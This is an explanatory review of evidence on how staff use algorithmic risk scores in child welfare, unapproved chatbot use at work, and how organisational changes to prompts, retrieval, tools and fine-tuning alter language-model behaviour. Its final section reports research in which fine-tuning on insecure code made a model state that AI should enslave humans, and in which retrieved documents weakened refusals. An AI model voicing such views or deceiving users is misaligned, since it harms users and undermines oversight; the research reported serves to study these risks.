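The county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied introduced its risk score, which had an AUC of 0.762, on 16 December 2021. Because of a limitation in the case-management software, teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. The researchers therefore set out to use the afternoon teams as a comparison group. They obtained about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023, each covering one child in one report.

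The method they describe is difference-in-differences. It compares the change over time in a group that gets something new with the change in a group that doesn't. With invented figures for the share of reports screened in:

| Session | Before the score | After the score | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Morning | 50% | 46% | −4 points |
| Afternoon | 40% | 39% | −1 point |

The estimated effect of the score is −4 minus −1, or −3 points. This estimate assumes that without the score, the morning rate would have changed by as much as the afternoon rate did. The two groups don't need to start at the same level.

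The researchers could not compare morning and afternoon sessions from before the score was introduced because the county's timestamps were unreliable. They concede in their discussion of limitations that this made a difference-in-differences estimate impossible, although the abstract presents the study as one. After the score was introduced, morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, with the same average risk score of 11. It is unknown how much of that gap already existed. The sessions also handled somewhat different reports. For example, medical staff made 18% of afternoon reports and 15% of morning reports.

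The paper is also inconsistent about low-risk reports. According to the abstract, the score reduced the share that teams screened in, but a passage in the results attributes the overall effect to an increase. The tables are a better guide. The model with the most controls uses about 22,800 records, because the rest lacked information about the supervisor. Adding up its coefficients gives the following changes when the score was available, in percentage points of all reports in each risk category.

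| Risk category | Screened in | Formal investigation | Informal assessment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Very low | −3.7 | +1.2 | −4.9 |
| Low | −4.0 | +2.5 | −6.5 |
| Medium | −2.2 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| High | +4.8 | +7.1 | −2.6 |
| Very high | +1.6 | +3.0 | −1.6 |

The abstract is right about the direction of the effect for low-risk reports, though the figure for the very low category could easily be due to chance. The table doesn't support two of the abstract's other statements. The largest increase is in the high category, although the abstract says the effects did not extend to higher-risk reports. Informal assessments also fell in every category, whereas the abstract describes a shift towards this less intrusive track.

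Another set of tables compares teams that consulted the score with teams that didn't. Teams that consulted it screened in a smaller share of cases at every level of risk, but this comparison is weaker because teams chose when to consult the score. The only finding common to both approaches is that the score led to slightly fewer investigations of low-risk families, and even that depends on a comparison group with no baseline.

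The effect, whatever it was, faded even though teams consulted the score more often over time. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff may have learned what they could from the score or stopped paying attention to it, or that the model may have become less accurate as reporting patterns changed after the pandemic. An agency that measures its staff's response in the first three months shouldn't assume the result will hold a year later.

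The way the software displayed scores also affected decisions. It coloured each score from green to red, and the researchers compared reports just above and just below each change of colour. Teams screened in and formally investigated more of the reports just above the boundary between orange and red than just below it, though the families on either side had almost the same estimated risk. Most of the other boundaries made no difference. A county could therefore change some decisions by moving the boundary between orange and red, without changing the model.

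On busy days the county has to deal with every report the same day, and the lead supervisor decides alone on any that the team didn't reach in its hour. On quieter days, those reports go to an afternoon team or wait until the next day. So the mix of afternoon reports depends partly on how busy the morning was, which weakens the comparison further.

The practice also removes the safeguard of group discussion. Haim and Vaithianathan are less worried about staff deferring to the score in this county because a group discusses every report, but a supervisor clearing the backlog decides alone. Grimon and Mills found that their score improved equity between groups of children more when larger teams used it. The county permits these solo decisions, so they are not a workaround, but they are a different way of using the score, and results from team sessions may not apply to them.

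Vaithianathan has a professional interest in the subject because she and her colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in Auckland built the tool that Grimon and Mills tested. The paper suggests that agencies consider making investigation the default for high scores and asking teams to explain any exceptions. Its evidence only weakly supports such a rule, although authors who wanted only to promote these tools would be unlikely to report effects this small.

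### Recordings of screening meetings

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on video of screening meetings, which is much rarer than decision records. Douglas County, Colorado, agreed to videotape the meetings soon after it introduced a score, and the researchers transcribed 41 of them, covering 207 reports. The county decided at random which teams could see the score. Those teams were supposed to discuss each report and form a view before opening the score and taking it into account.

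When a score matched their view, workers noted this and moved on, and the transcripts contain no case of anyone questioning such a score. Scores in the middle of the range got little attention, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed how often children with each score were later removed from home, which was less than 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20. Those rates might have helped workers interpret a 12, but the teams discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

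Workers engaged with the score most when it surprised them, and they usually explained the surprise as a fault in the tool. They argued that it gave too much weight to old events or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context. One team screened out a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns about the parents' substance use. Their objection was reasonable because the model doesn't use the current allegation. Other explanations were wrong. Some workers expected high scores for families in which a parent had a criminal record, but the tool did not use criminal records.

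The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody had been able to rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team reconsidered. In the other, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one worker uneasy enough to alert the colleagues handling that case.

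Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the score among workers. They opened it as the procedure required, sometimes guessed it beforehand as a game, and didn't see it as a threat to their profession. The transcripts don't show staff hostility that would explain the tool's small effect. The order of the steps is at least as likely a cause, because the team already had a view to defend when it saw the score.

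The researchers also checked whether teams were more likely to screen in reports with high scores and found no significant association. They took this as confirmation that scores rarely changed decisions. With so few reports, the test could have missed a modest effect, and the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills is another reason not to rely on this result.

### A randomised trial with fewer injuries

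Grimon and Mills ran their trial of 4,681 children in a different large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The software randomly chose whether the team could see each household's score, and a household that was reported again normally kept its assignment. The researchers then linked the children to statewide hospital records.

Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17. This result just misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), and all six components fell.

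The evidence is good but not conclusive. The researchers specified the six outcomes before the analysis, but not the index that combined them. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, they added the detailed hospital outcomes in September 2022, about six months after the trial ended and just after they received the codebooks for the data. Both main p-values are close to the conventional cut-off, so a few different choices in the analysis might have changed how the result looked.

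Unexpectedly, the score seems to have worked by changing which families teams chose to investigate among those with similar scores. Teams with the score did not investigate more families overall or more of the high-scoring ones, and the share screened in hardly varied with the score, whether or not it was available to the team. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children whom teams screened in with the score available, compared with 6% without it. Children whom teams screened out with the score available also had fewer of the worrying hospital visits afterwards, although this difference was of borderline significance.

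Grimon and Mills think that the score summed up the family's history, which let the team give more attention to the new allegation. When the score was available, words about custody and siblings became more common in the teams' notes, as did words about what was new or urgent. Word counts are weak evidence of what people were thinking, but the explanation also fits the finding that nearly all the benefit was in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

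If a score can improve decisions without making teams agree with it more often, the missing association between scores and decisions in the Douglas County transcripts doesn't show that the score had no effect. An agency that monitored only the rate of agreement would have missed the benefit in this trial.

The two counties also used their scores at different points. In the trial, someone read out the score after the caller's account and before the team deliberated, whereas in Douglas County the team deliberated first. This could explain why the score redirected attention in one county and mostly prompted excuses in the other, but nobody has tested it. Douglas County also had its own larger randomised trial. Eiermann and colleagues report that the score made workers there slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases. Grimon and Mills note that this trial was too small to detect effects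 on the children, so it neither confirms nor contradicts their result.

### Overrides of miscalculated scores

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in use since 2016, formally gives staff less freedom. In its early years, a placement score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory" label, and the call screener needed a supervisor's approval to screen out the report. The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding some wrong values into the model, often a zero in place of the recorded value, so staff had unknowingly seen incorrect scores.

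De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to check whether people follow a wrong score. For reports up to December 2017, they compared the displayed score with the one the model should have produced. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. The results of investigations supported these choices, as the county provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases that staff had screened in, compared with 15% of the others.

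Staff were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high, and clearly did so only in the top band. They screened in 66% of all reports with a mandatory label and 57% of those given the label by mistake, still well above the 45% for reports in general. The study can't show whether the wrong label led staff to investigate some families unnecessarily or whether those families had other problems that justified a visit.

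These results could have occurred even if no one noticed an error. A screener who hears a worrying call and finds a long history in the database may screen in the report whatever the score. Much the same pattern would have appeared if staff had ignored the tool completely, but they hadn't. Among reports whose correct score warranted the mandatory label, the share screened in rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it. Staff seem to have used the score while continuing to weigh other information.

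Staff could compensate for the faulty scores because they still had the original records and many had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether newer staff would do as well. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) found no evidence that experience affected how well staff compensated. But newer workers followed the score more closely than colleagues who had worked without it, and senior workers screened in more reports at the same score. Child-welfare agencies lose staff quickly, so a study of how people use a score can go out of date even if the model and the procedure stay the same.

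### Racial disparities

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports that a 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues found that the Allegheny tool's predicted decisions were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. The news agency AP described Carnegie Mellon research that similarly found that the tool, in its first years, flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory investigation and that workers disagreed with its scores about a third of the time.

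Other researchers credit the tool instead. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a study by Rittenhouse and colleagues that found the same tool reduced the gap between Black and white children in screening, case openings and removals. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the screening gap narrowed slightly, but not significantly.

These findings can all be true because they use different comparisons. Suppose the gap in screening rates was 10 points before the tool, would be 15 points if the score alone decided, and is 8 points when workers use the score. Workers then reduce the gap from the 15 points that the score alone would produce, and the tool reduces it from the 10 points that workers produced without it. The county has never let the score decide alone, so the 15-point figure would have to come from a simulation and would depend on the threshold the researchers assumed.

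Cheng and Chouldechova found that Black and white children with the same score had different screening rates, but the difference disappeared once they accounted for the details of the report and the faulty scores. Some of what looks like workers treating children differently by race may therefore come from a software error that affected one group more than the other.

Results from elsewhere are mixed as well. In the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills estimate that the score reduced investigations of Black children by 13 percentage points, but the sample included only 170 Black children and the estimate is imprecise. In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact among US Children*, Eiermann (2024) analysed more than a million investigations in 121 counties. Agencies that adopted risk tools confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children but more often among poor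 children and those at high risk. These agencies used the tools during investigations, after screening, so the results may not apply to hotlines.

None of this shows that overrides generally make decisions fairer. To find out whether they do, an agency would have to compare its own decisions with and without the score, and check what later happened to the children it screened out. A smaller racial gap could mean that fewer Black families face needless investigations, or that the agency is missing more Black children who need help.

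### Changing the answers to change the result

Staff who can't override a result may be able to change the inputs. Saxena and Guha observed 80 meetings and interviewed 20 staff at a Wisconsin child-welfare agency that used the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) assessment. To complete it, a caseworker answers 104 questions about a foster child. Clinicians designed CANS to help people discuss a child's needs and plan care, but the state had added an algorithm that uses the answers to recommend services, set the level of foster home and calculate the foster parents' pay.

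Caseworkers altered the answers to get the result they wanted. Good foster homes are scarce and the basic rate is low, so caseworkers sometimes could raise the payment and keep a placement from ending only by exaggerating a child's needs. Some foster parents demanded the rate they had received for a previous child. When the algorithm recommended residential care and no place was free, staff changed the scores to fit the homes that were available. Experienced workers showed new ones how to do this without attracting attention.

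One reason staff raised scores was clinical. CANS covers the past 30 days, so the form had no place for foreseeable needs. A consultant described a child who became severely ill around the holidays each year, and a foster parent had to stop working as a result. Staff raised the child's scores beforehand to account for this.

The payment rule also works against good care, because staff repeat the assessment every six months and the payment falls when a child improves. An earlier paper by Saxena and colleagues, *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), quotes supervisors who thought that the assessment had become a bargaining tool and that children's mental health got little attention in it.

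These workarounds are harder to detect than overrides because the recorded answers and result look ordinary. They also damage any model later trained on the records.

Suppose an agency has 100 foster children, 20 with high needs and 80 with moderate needs. Within a year, placements break down for 10 of the high-needs children (50%) and 8 of the moderate-needs children (10%). Caseworkers had recorded 20 of the moderate-needs children as high-needs to get their foster parents a higher rate, and 2 of those 20 placements broke down, also 10%.

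| | Children | Breakdowns | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High needs, true | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Moderate needs, true | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| High needs, as recorded | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Moderate needs, as recorded | 60 | 6 | 10% |

Twenty children have records that overstate their needs, so the algorithm may recommend therapy they don't need or a home for more difficult children. The records do further harm if the agency later trains a model on them to predict breakdowns. The model assigns a 30% risk to children recorded as having high needs, which is too low for those whose needs really are high and too high for those with inflated answers. Its AUC drops from 0.72 to 0.66.

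A test on held-out records from the same agency wouldn't reveal the problem. Those records contain the same inflated answers, so the model would predict 30% and the testers would observe 30%. The error would appear once the workaround ended. If the agency raised the basic rate and staff began answering honestly, 50% of the placements marked high-needs would break down while the model still predicted 30%. The agency would then need to retrain the model on new records.

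The real effect could be larger. If the extra money helped, even fewer of the 20 placements would break down, and the model would learn to associate high needs with even lower risk.

Some evidence suggests that assessment records differ from caseworkers' views. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) compared scores from a risk assessment developed in Washington State with notes by the caseworkers who had used it, and found that the scores did not reflect the family risks described in the notes. More than 30 states have adopted that assessment, and developers have built it into more complex algorithms. The mismatch doesn't prove that anyone changed answers on purpose, since hurried or inconsistent scoring would produce the same result.

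Hotline scores are less vulnerable to this workaround because they are calculated from existing records rather than from the screener's ratings of the family. But people entered those records too, often under the kind of pressure that led Alter's social workers to log unfinished cases as complete.

### Transcripts, logs and interviews

Each method of observing staff missed something that another recorded. The transcripts from Douglas County show what people said when the score appeared, including mistaken beliefs about its inputs that no log would contain. But transcription is slow, the county failed to save 11 of its 52 recordings properly, and workers remarked on camera that researchers were watching them. A few dozen meetings are enough to learn how teams talk about a score, but too few to measure a small change in their decisions.

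Logs cover thousands of cases, and they made it possible to study the Allegheny fault because the county could compare the scores staff had seen with corrected ones. But logs depend on what staff enter. In the Colorado trial, teams' notes mentioned the score in 73% of the cases where it was available, and some teams probably looked at it without writing it down. Inflated answers in a CANS record also look the same as accurate ones.

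Saxena and Guha learned from interviews why caseworkers inflated the answers. But people have reason to talk about such things only if they trust the interviewer, and their memory of routine work is unreliable. The county's data showed that use of the score was rising, but Haim and Vaithianathan got a different impression from talking with screeners.

A county could learn more from its logs if teams entered a provisional decision before opening the score. The logs would then include every reversal and the score that preceded it. But teams would be committing themselves before they saw the score, as they did in Douglas County, and a score that helps by directing attention early in the discussion might then stop helping.

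## Finding chatbot use that nobody approved

In 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a Children's Court report assessing the risks to a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences. According to the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), the report listed "age-appropriate toys" among the parents' strengths, although one was a doll that the father had used for sexual purposes. The team manager signed the report. About a week later, a departmental lawyer noticed the odd language, and the department withdrew the report. The errors did not change any decision about the child.

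Shadow use means using an AI tool at work without the organisation's approval. The Victorian department had no specific rules on chatbots at the time, and the worker used one to save time and make the work look more professional.

When nurses mute an alert or caseworkers inflate an assessment, they change how a tested system is used. With shadow use, the organisation may have carefully tested one tool while its staff use another. It can then fill in almost none of its list of test conditions for the tool that produced the work. It doesn't know which model answered, because the company behind a public chatbot can change the model at any time. The chatbot has none of the local instructions the organisation would have written for it. The conversation is in the employee's own account, so nobody can replay the case later the way a hospital can with stored sepsis scores.

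Shadow use can also distort the evaluation of the approved tool. Suppose a hospital compares wards that have its approved assistant with wards that don't. A discharge letter takes 15 minutes to write unaided and 10 minutes with any chatbot. If 40% of the staff on the comparison wards secretly use ChatGPT, those wards average 13 minutes per letter, and the hospital measures a saving of 3 minutes instead of 5.

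### What surveys count

Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* reports on a December 2025 survey of 518 American health workers, about half of them care providers and half administrators, about AI tools that their organisation had not authorised. 40% said they had encountered such a tool at work but had not used it, and another 17% said they had used one. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* combines the two groups in its headline, but most of these people said they had not used the tools.

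Wolters Kluwer (2026) adds in a press release that one in ten had used an unauthorised tool for direct patient care. If this means a tenth of all respondents, as Fierce Healthcare reports, it is about 52 people, or more than half of those who had used such a tool for any purpose. Among the reasons users gave, about half cited faster work, and a third said that they had no approved tool or that the approved one lacked a function they wanted. Curiosity was a reason for 26% of the providers and 10% of the administrators who had used one, but these are only about ten and five people.

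Wolters Kluwer paid for the survey and sells a competing AI tool for clinicians, which the report promotes on its last page. The report gives no response rate and does not reproduce the full questionnaire. A high figure would benefit Wolters Kluwer, but 17% is lower than most other surveys have found.

*General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports an academic survey of British family doctors (GPs), conducted through a professional network. KPMG (2025), a consultancy, surveyed Canadian public servants. NL Times' *Over half of municipal workers are using AI* (2025) covers local government in the Netherlands. Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI's allure drives some users into the shadows* (2026) reports on a market research firm's survey of American health workers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and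 Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 global study. *Shadow AI at Work*, from the trade site AI CERTs, describes a survey for Microsoft, which sells an AI assistant to employers.

| Reported by | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Wolters Kluwer | 518 US health workers | Have used an unauthorised AI tool | 17% |
| KPMG | 349 Canadian public servants | Use publicly available AI tools for work | 24% |
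| Blease and colleagues | 1,005 UK GPs | Have ever used generative AI in clinical practice | 25% |
| Canale and Soulis | 48,000 people worldwide | Have used AI in ways that break their employer's policy | 44% |
| NL Times | Dutch municipal employees | Use AI at work, without formal guidelines | 55% |
| Managed Healthcare Executive | 136 US frontline health workers | Use a generic AI tool for work at least monthly | 58% |
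| AI CERTs | 2,003 UK employees | Use unapproved AI tools | 71% |

Much of the spread comes from what each survey counts. A public chatbot may be an approved one, and some of the GPs were using a medical note-taking tool that their practice may have bought. The GP survey also supports either a very low or a fairly high estimate of shadow use, depending on what "unapproved" means. Only 35 of the 1,005 GPs said their employer had prohibited generative AI, so at most 3.5% reported using it against a ban. But only 107 said their employer had encouraged it, so at least 142 of the 249 users, or 14% of all respondents, were using it without encouragement.

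Many employees couldn't say correctly whether their chatbot use was approved, even if they wanted to. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) found that of 65 people in a software organisation, 41 knew of no AI policy and another 18 knew of one but were unclear about its details. Some official surveys don't ask about approval. Dunton (2026) reports in *People Survey 2025* that Britain's civil service now asks staff whether AI saves them at least an hour a week, and a quarter say it does. That figure includes time saved with approved tools.

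Surveys that ask about colleagues or whole organisations produce higher figures than surveys that ask people about themselves. Blease and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of British public-sector professionals in which 45% knew of colleagues using generative AI but only 22% used it themselves. This gap can arise even if everyone answers truthfully. If 10% of staff use a chatbot and each person knows the habits of five colleagues, the chance of knowing at least one user is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of healthcare organisations do so at least sometimes. Similarly, an organisation counts even if only one department uses one unapproved tool.

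However, people do hide their use. In the global study that Canale and Soulis cite, 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI. The figures also go out of date quickly. *Nurses' daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026) reports that 32% of nurses use some form of AI daily, twice the earlier level.

An organisation that wants to know how many of its own staff use unapproved chatbots shouldn't borrow a percentage from a survey done elsewhere. It should survey them about specific behaviour, with questions such as "In the past 30 days, have you used any chatbot other than the hospital's own assistant for work on a patient's case?" Staff can answer that without knowing the hospital's chatbot policy.

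### How people do with general chatbots

The chatbots that staff choose for themselves often have excellent published test scores. A randomised study of medical questions suggests that relying on such scores instead of local evaluation can be badly misleading.

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a health website. Each group gave 600 responses.

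The models did far better when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly.

| Stage | Share that included a relevant condition |
|---|---:|
| Model reads the full scenario and answers alone | 95% on average |
| Model mentions a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant names a relevant condition in the final answer | under 35% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants using the models. The models alone chose the correct next step 56% of the time on average. Participants using them did so in fewer than 45% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

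Participants often left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models' answers also varied with small changes in wording. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

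Even when the right condition came up, participants struggled to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants put 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 39% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than at random. The scoring accounts for part of the drop between the last two rows of the table. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched, so shorter lists had fewer chances to match.

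Common substitutes for testing with people didn't predict these results. A model could score over 80% on medical exam questions about the relevant conditions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not show which scenarios real people would find hard.

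The fall from 95% to under 35% is not a fair estimate for doctors or nurses, who know which symptoms to mention and can recognise many bad suggestions. The scenarios were also written exercises in which nobody was ill. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and today's models are much more capable. One that reliably asked for missing symptoms might close much of the gap. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but think it is unclear whether the people using them would do better too.

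The study does give professionals a reason not to treat a model's score when tested alone as a measure of their work with it. Bean and colleagues cite earlier research in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone. In another study, doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and the model alone did best. Professional knowledge evidently doesn't guarantee good use of a correct answer.

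Whether shadow use harms patients also depends on what staff would have done otherwise. Doctors in Petersson, Irgang and colleagues' *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (2026) described using chatbots for a second opinion and for help with rare cases. The chatbot may well have improved the decision if the alternative was a quick web search, but the patient may have been worse off if it replaced a call to a specialist. A hospital can test this by giving its own clinicians realistic cases with and without the chatbot, but it first has to find out which chatbot they use and what they use it for.

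### What logs, documents and interviews miss

The Victorian department began with its network records, which showed that nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had opened the ChatGPT website on a department device between July and December 2023. The figure includes anyone who looked once out of curiosity and leaves out anyone who used only a personal phone. The records did not show what people had typed or what ChatGPT had replied. The worker denied entering personal information, and the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner had to infer from the report and colleagues' accounts that the denial was probably untrue.

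The department's chief information officer then emailed the nearly 900 employees to ask for examples of "constructive and safe use", and ten replied. The email was a poor way to get candid answers because it came from a senior manager, the department had just examined the recipients' browsing, and the wording invited only favourable examples.

Device records can reveal AI tools that network records miss, such as an installed program or a model that runs entirely on a laptop. But Canale and Soulis point out that a list of installed products won't include a short script an employee has written. Their scanner deliberately does not read the content of anyone's work, so an organisation using one like it could learn that a tool was present but not whether staff had used it to draft an invitation or a discharge summary.

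Neither kind of record covers equipment that the organisation doesn't control. The Swedish doctors mostly used personal accounts and private devices. Carters' *Provincial Regulator Weighs in on AI Transcription Tools After Hospital Privacy Breach* (2026) describes how an unapproved AI transcription tool automatically recorded doctors at an Ontario hospital discussing patients in an online meeting. The account belonged to a doctor who had left the hospital more than a year earlier. According to a copy of the regulator's letter in the AI Incident Database, he had installed the tool on his own device, and it found the meeting through an invitation he still received. A scan of the hospital's computers would not have found the tool because it wasn't installed on any of them.

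Another approach is to look for signs of AI in finished documents. Senior staff in Victoria reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year, and found 100 with signs that someone might have used ChatGPT. The signs included American spelling, unusually sophisticated language and overly positive descriptions of families. Reviewers sometimes disagreed, because the unit's work had broader problems and they couldn't always tell a chatbot's mistakes from a person's. The true number could be higher or lower than 100, since reviewers may have flagged some documents written entirely by people and missed chatbot text that a careful user had edited.

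Sometimes outsiders bring unapproved chatbot use to light. In June 2025 a federal court in New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case, and three weeks later defence lawyers wrote to the court about its errors. In a letter to the courts' administrative office, Judge Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the rules of both the judge's office and the law school. Staff had then published an early draft by mistake, before the usual reviews and citation checks. The Senate Judiciary Committee says that this ruling and another from a Mississippi court misquoted state law, referred to people who had no part in the case and included invented quotations.

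Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to check a court's citations. Few patients or families can check a medical note, so the known incidents probably overrepresent settings where someone examines the work closely. They also overrepresent bad results, since a correct paragraph from an unapproved chatbot gives nobody a reason to complain. An organisation can't estimate the frequency or error rate of shadow use from incidents alone.

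Interviews are better for learning what staff use chatbots for and what the approved tools lack. The Joint Research Centre (2026), the European Commission's research service, interviewed 31 people about AI in eight public administrations and found civil servants experimenting with commercial tools outside official channels. Open questions can bring this out without accusing anyone. When Petersson and colleagues asked doctors how AI had changed their work, some volunteered that they used unapproved tools. But the survey included only doctors who already used AI, so it can't show how common shadow use is among Swedish doctors. Like the caseworkers who inflated assessments, people may also hold back if they don't trust the interviewer.

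### A survey that hides individual answers

An anonymous survey reaches more people than interviews, but staff may not believe that it is anonymous. A method called randomised response protects them even if the employer can see who gave each answer. Each person tosses a coin in private, then answers "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" could therefore mean only that the coin landed heads.

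Suppose 500 hospital staff answer the question about using a chatbot other than the hospital's own, and 300 of them, or 60%, say "yes".

| Coin | People expected | "Yes" answers | Meaning of "yes" |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Heads | 250 | 250 | Nothing |
| Tails | 250 | 50 | The person has used another chatbot |
| Total | 500 | 300 | |

Among the 250 people who answered truthfully, 50 had used another chatbot, which is 20%. Because the coin is random, the hospital can take 20% as its estimate for the whole staff. The general formula is:

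`share who have used it = 2 × share answering "yes" − 1`

If 60% answer "yes", the estimated share of people who have used another chatbot is 2 × 0.6 − 1, or 20%. That is one in three of those who said "yes", and the hospital can't tell which ones.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 500 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 29%. If everyone answered a direct question honestly, the interval would run from about 16% to 24%. The hospital would need roughly 3,000 people to get that precision with the coin, so the method suits a large health system better than a single clinic.

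The coin-flip method also depends on people following the instructions. Some who have never used an unapproved chatbot will dislike saying "yes" just because a coin came up heads. If one in ten of those who get heads says "no" instead, the share of "yes" answers falls from 60% to 55%, and the estimate drops from 20% to 10%. Staff should practise on a harmless question first. They should also use a real coin, since they may suspect that a coin on the employer's website records the result.

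A large organisation can test whether the coin is worth the trouble by randomly assigning half its staff to the coin version and asking the other half directly. If an estimated 20% of the coin group use other chatbots but only 8% of those asked directly admit it, staff are probably hiding some of their use. With 1,000 people in each half, the margin of error on that 12-point gap would be about 6 points.

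## Judging alignment evidence after an organisation changes the system

An organisation may know exactly which language model its staff use and still have little evidence of how that model will behave. The developer ran its alignment evaluations with particular instructions, tools and safeguards, and the organisation has usually changed several of them. For example, a company that connects the model to its payroll system might change any of these.

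| Change | Example in the payroll system | How it can alter behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions) | "Settle every query without involving HR" | Changes which goal the model favours when two conflict |
| Retrieved documents | Software adds passages from old pay policies to each question | The model may take what it reads as fact or as permission |
| Further training | Engineers train the model on 5,000 past replies | Can shift habits far outside the subject of the training |
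| Added tools | The model can now edit bank details | A mistake that used to be only text becomes an action |
| Removed approval step | A clerk no longer confirms each payment | Nobody catches a wrong action before it takes effect |
| Several agents | One agent checks hours, another tax, and another pays | Each may leave a problem for the others to fix |

The company may be entitled to make all of these changes, but some could be workarounds. For example, a manager might stop requiring the clerk's confirmation in order to clear a backlog.

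### Prompts and retrieved documents

A few standing instructions can make a large difference. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated a fully booked clinic in which each caller had a separate AI agent. To fit in an urgent patient, the agent had to move a routine appointment and rebook the displaced patient. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents did both in 70.5% of cases. When they failed, they had usually booked the urgent patient for a later day.

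The researchers then told every agent never to offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3%, and for Claude Sonnet 5 it rose from 65.3% to 91.8%. The same-day rule probably caused most of the improvement, because it was in all three sets of instructions they tried and these worked about equally well for Opus 5. If a manager deleted that rule because displaced patients complained, most of the gain might be lost even though the model hadn't changed.

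A prompt can also change what a group of agents achieves without much changing the agents' choices overall. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents shared a resource and could complete up to eight jobs. In some groups all nine agents had the same number in their prompts, and in others each had a different number. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts and differed only in how the prompts were distributed among the groups. Groups using a model called Sol completed an average of 5.12 jobs with a common number and 7.25 with different numbers, although the agents requested the option labelled A almost equally often, 160 times out of 216 with a common number and 158 with different numbers. Different numbers presumably spread the requests more evenly within each group, which testing agents one at a time could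 not have shown.

Retrieved documents can weaken a model's refusals even if the documents are harmless. *RAG LLMs Are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on harmful questions with and without retrieved documents. Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% without documents to 9.2% with them. A safe model with safe documents could still produce an unsafe answer, so a company can't solve the problem just by screening its documents.

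The way facts reach the model also affects its success rate. In the simulated clinic, teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents succeeded 92.8% of the time when patients gave all the relevant facts in one call, but only 56.9% when the facts arrived over several calls. The success rate of a single agent that handled every caller fell only from 96.8% to 92.6%.

### Further training

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

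The insecure code alone didn't cause this. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data said the code was for a security class. One plausible explanation is that the model learned something general about deceiving users, which it didn't learn from the classroom version.

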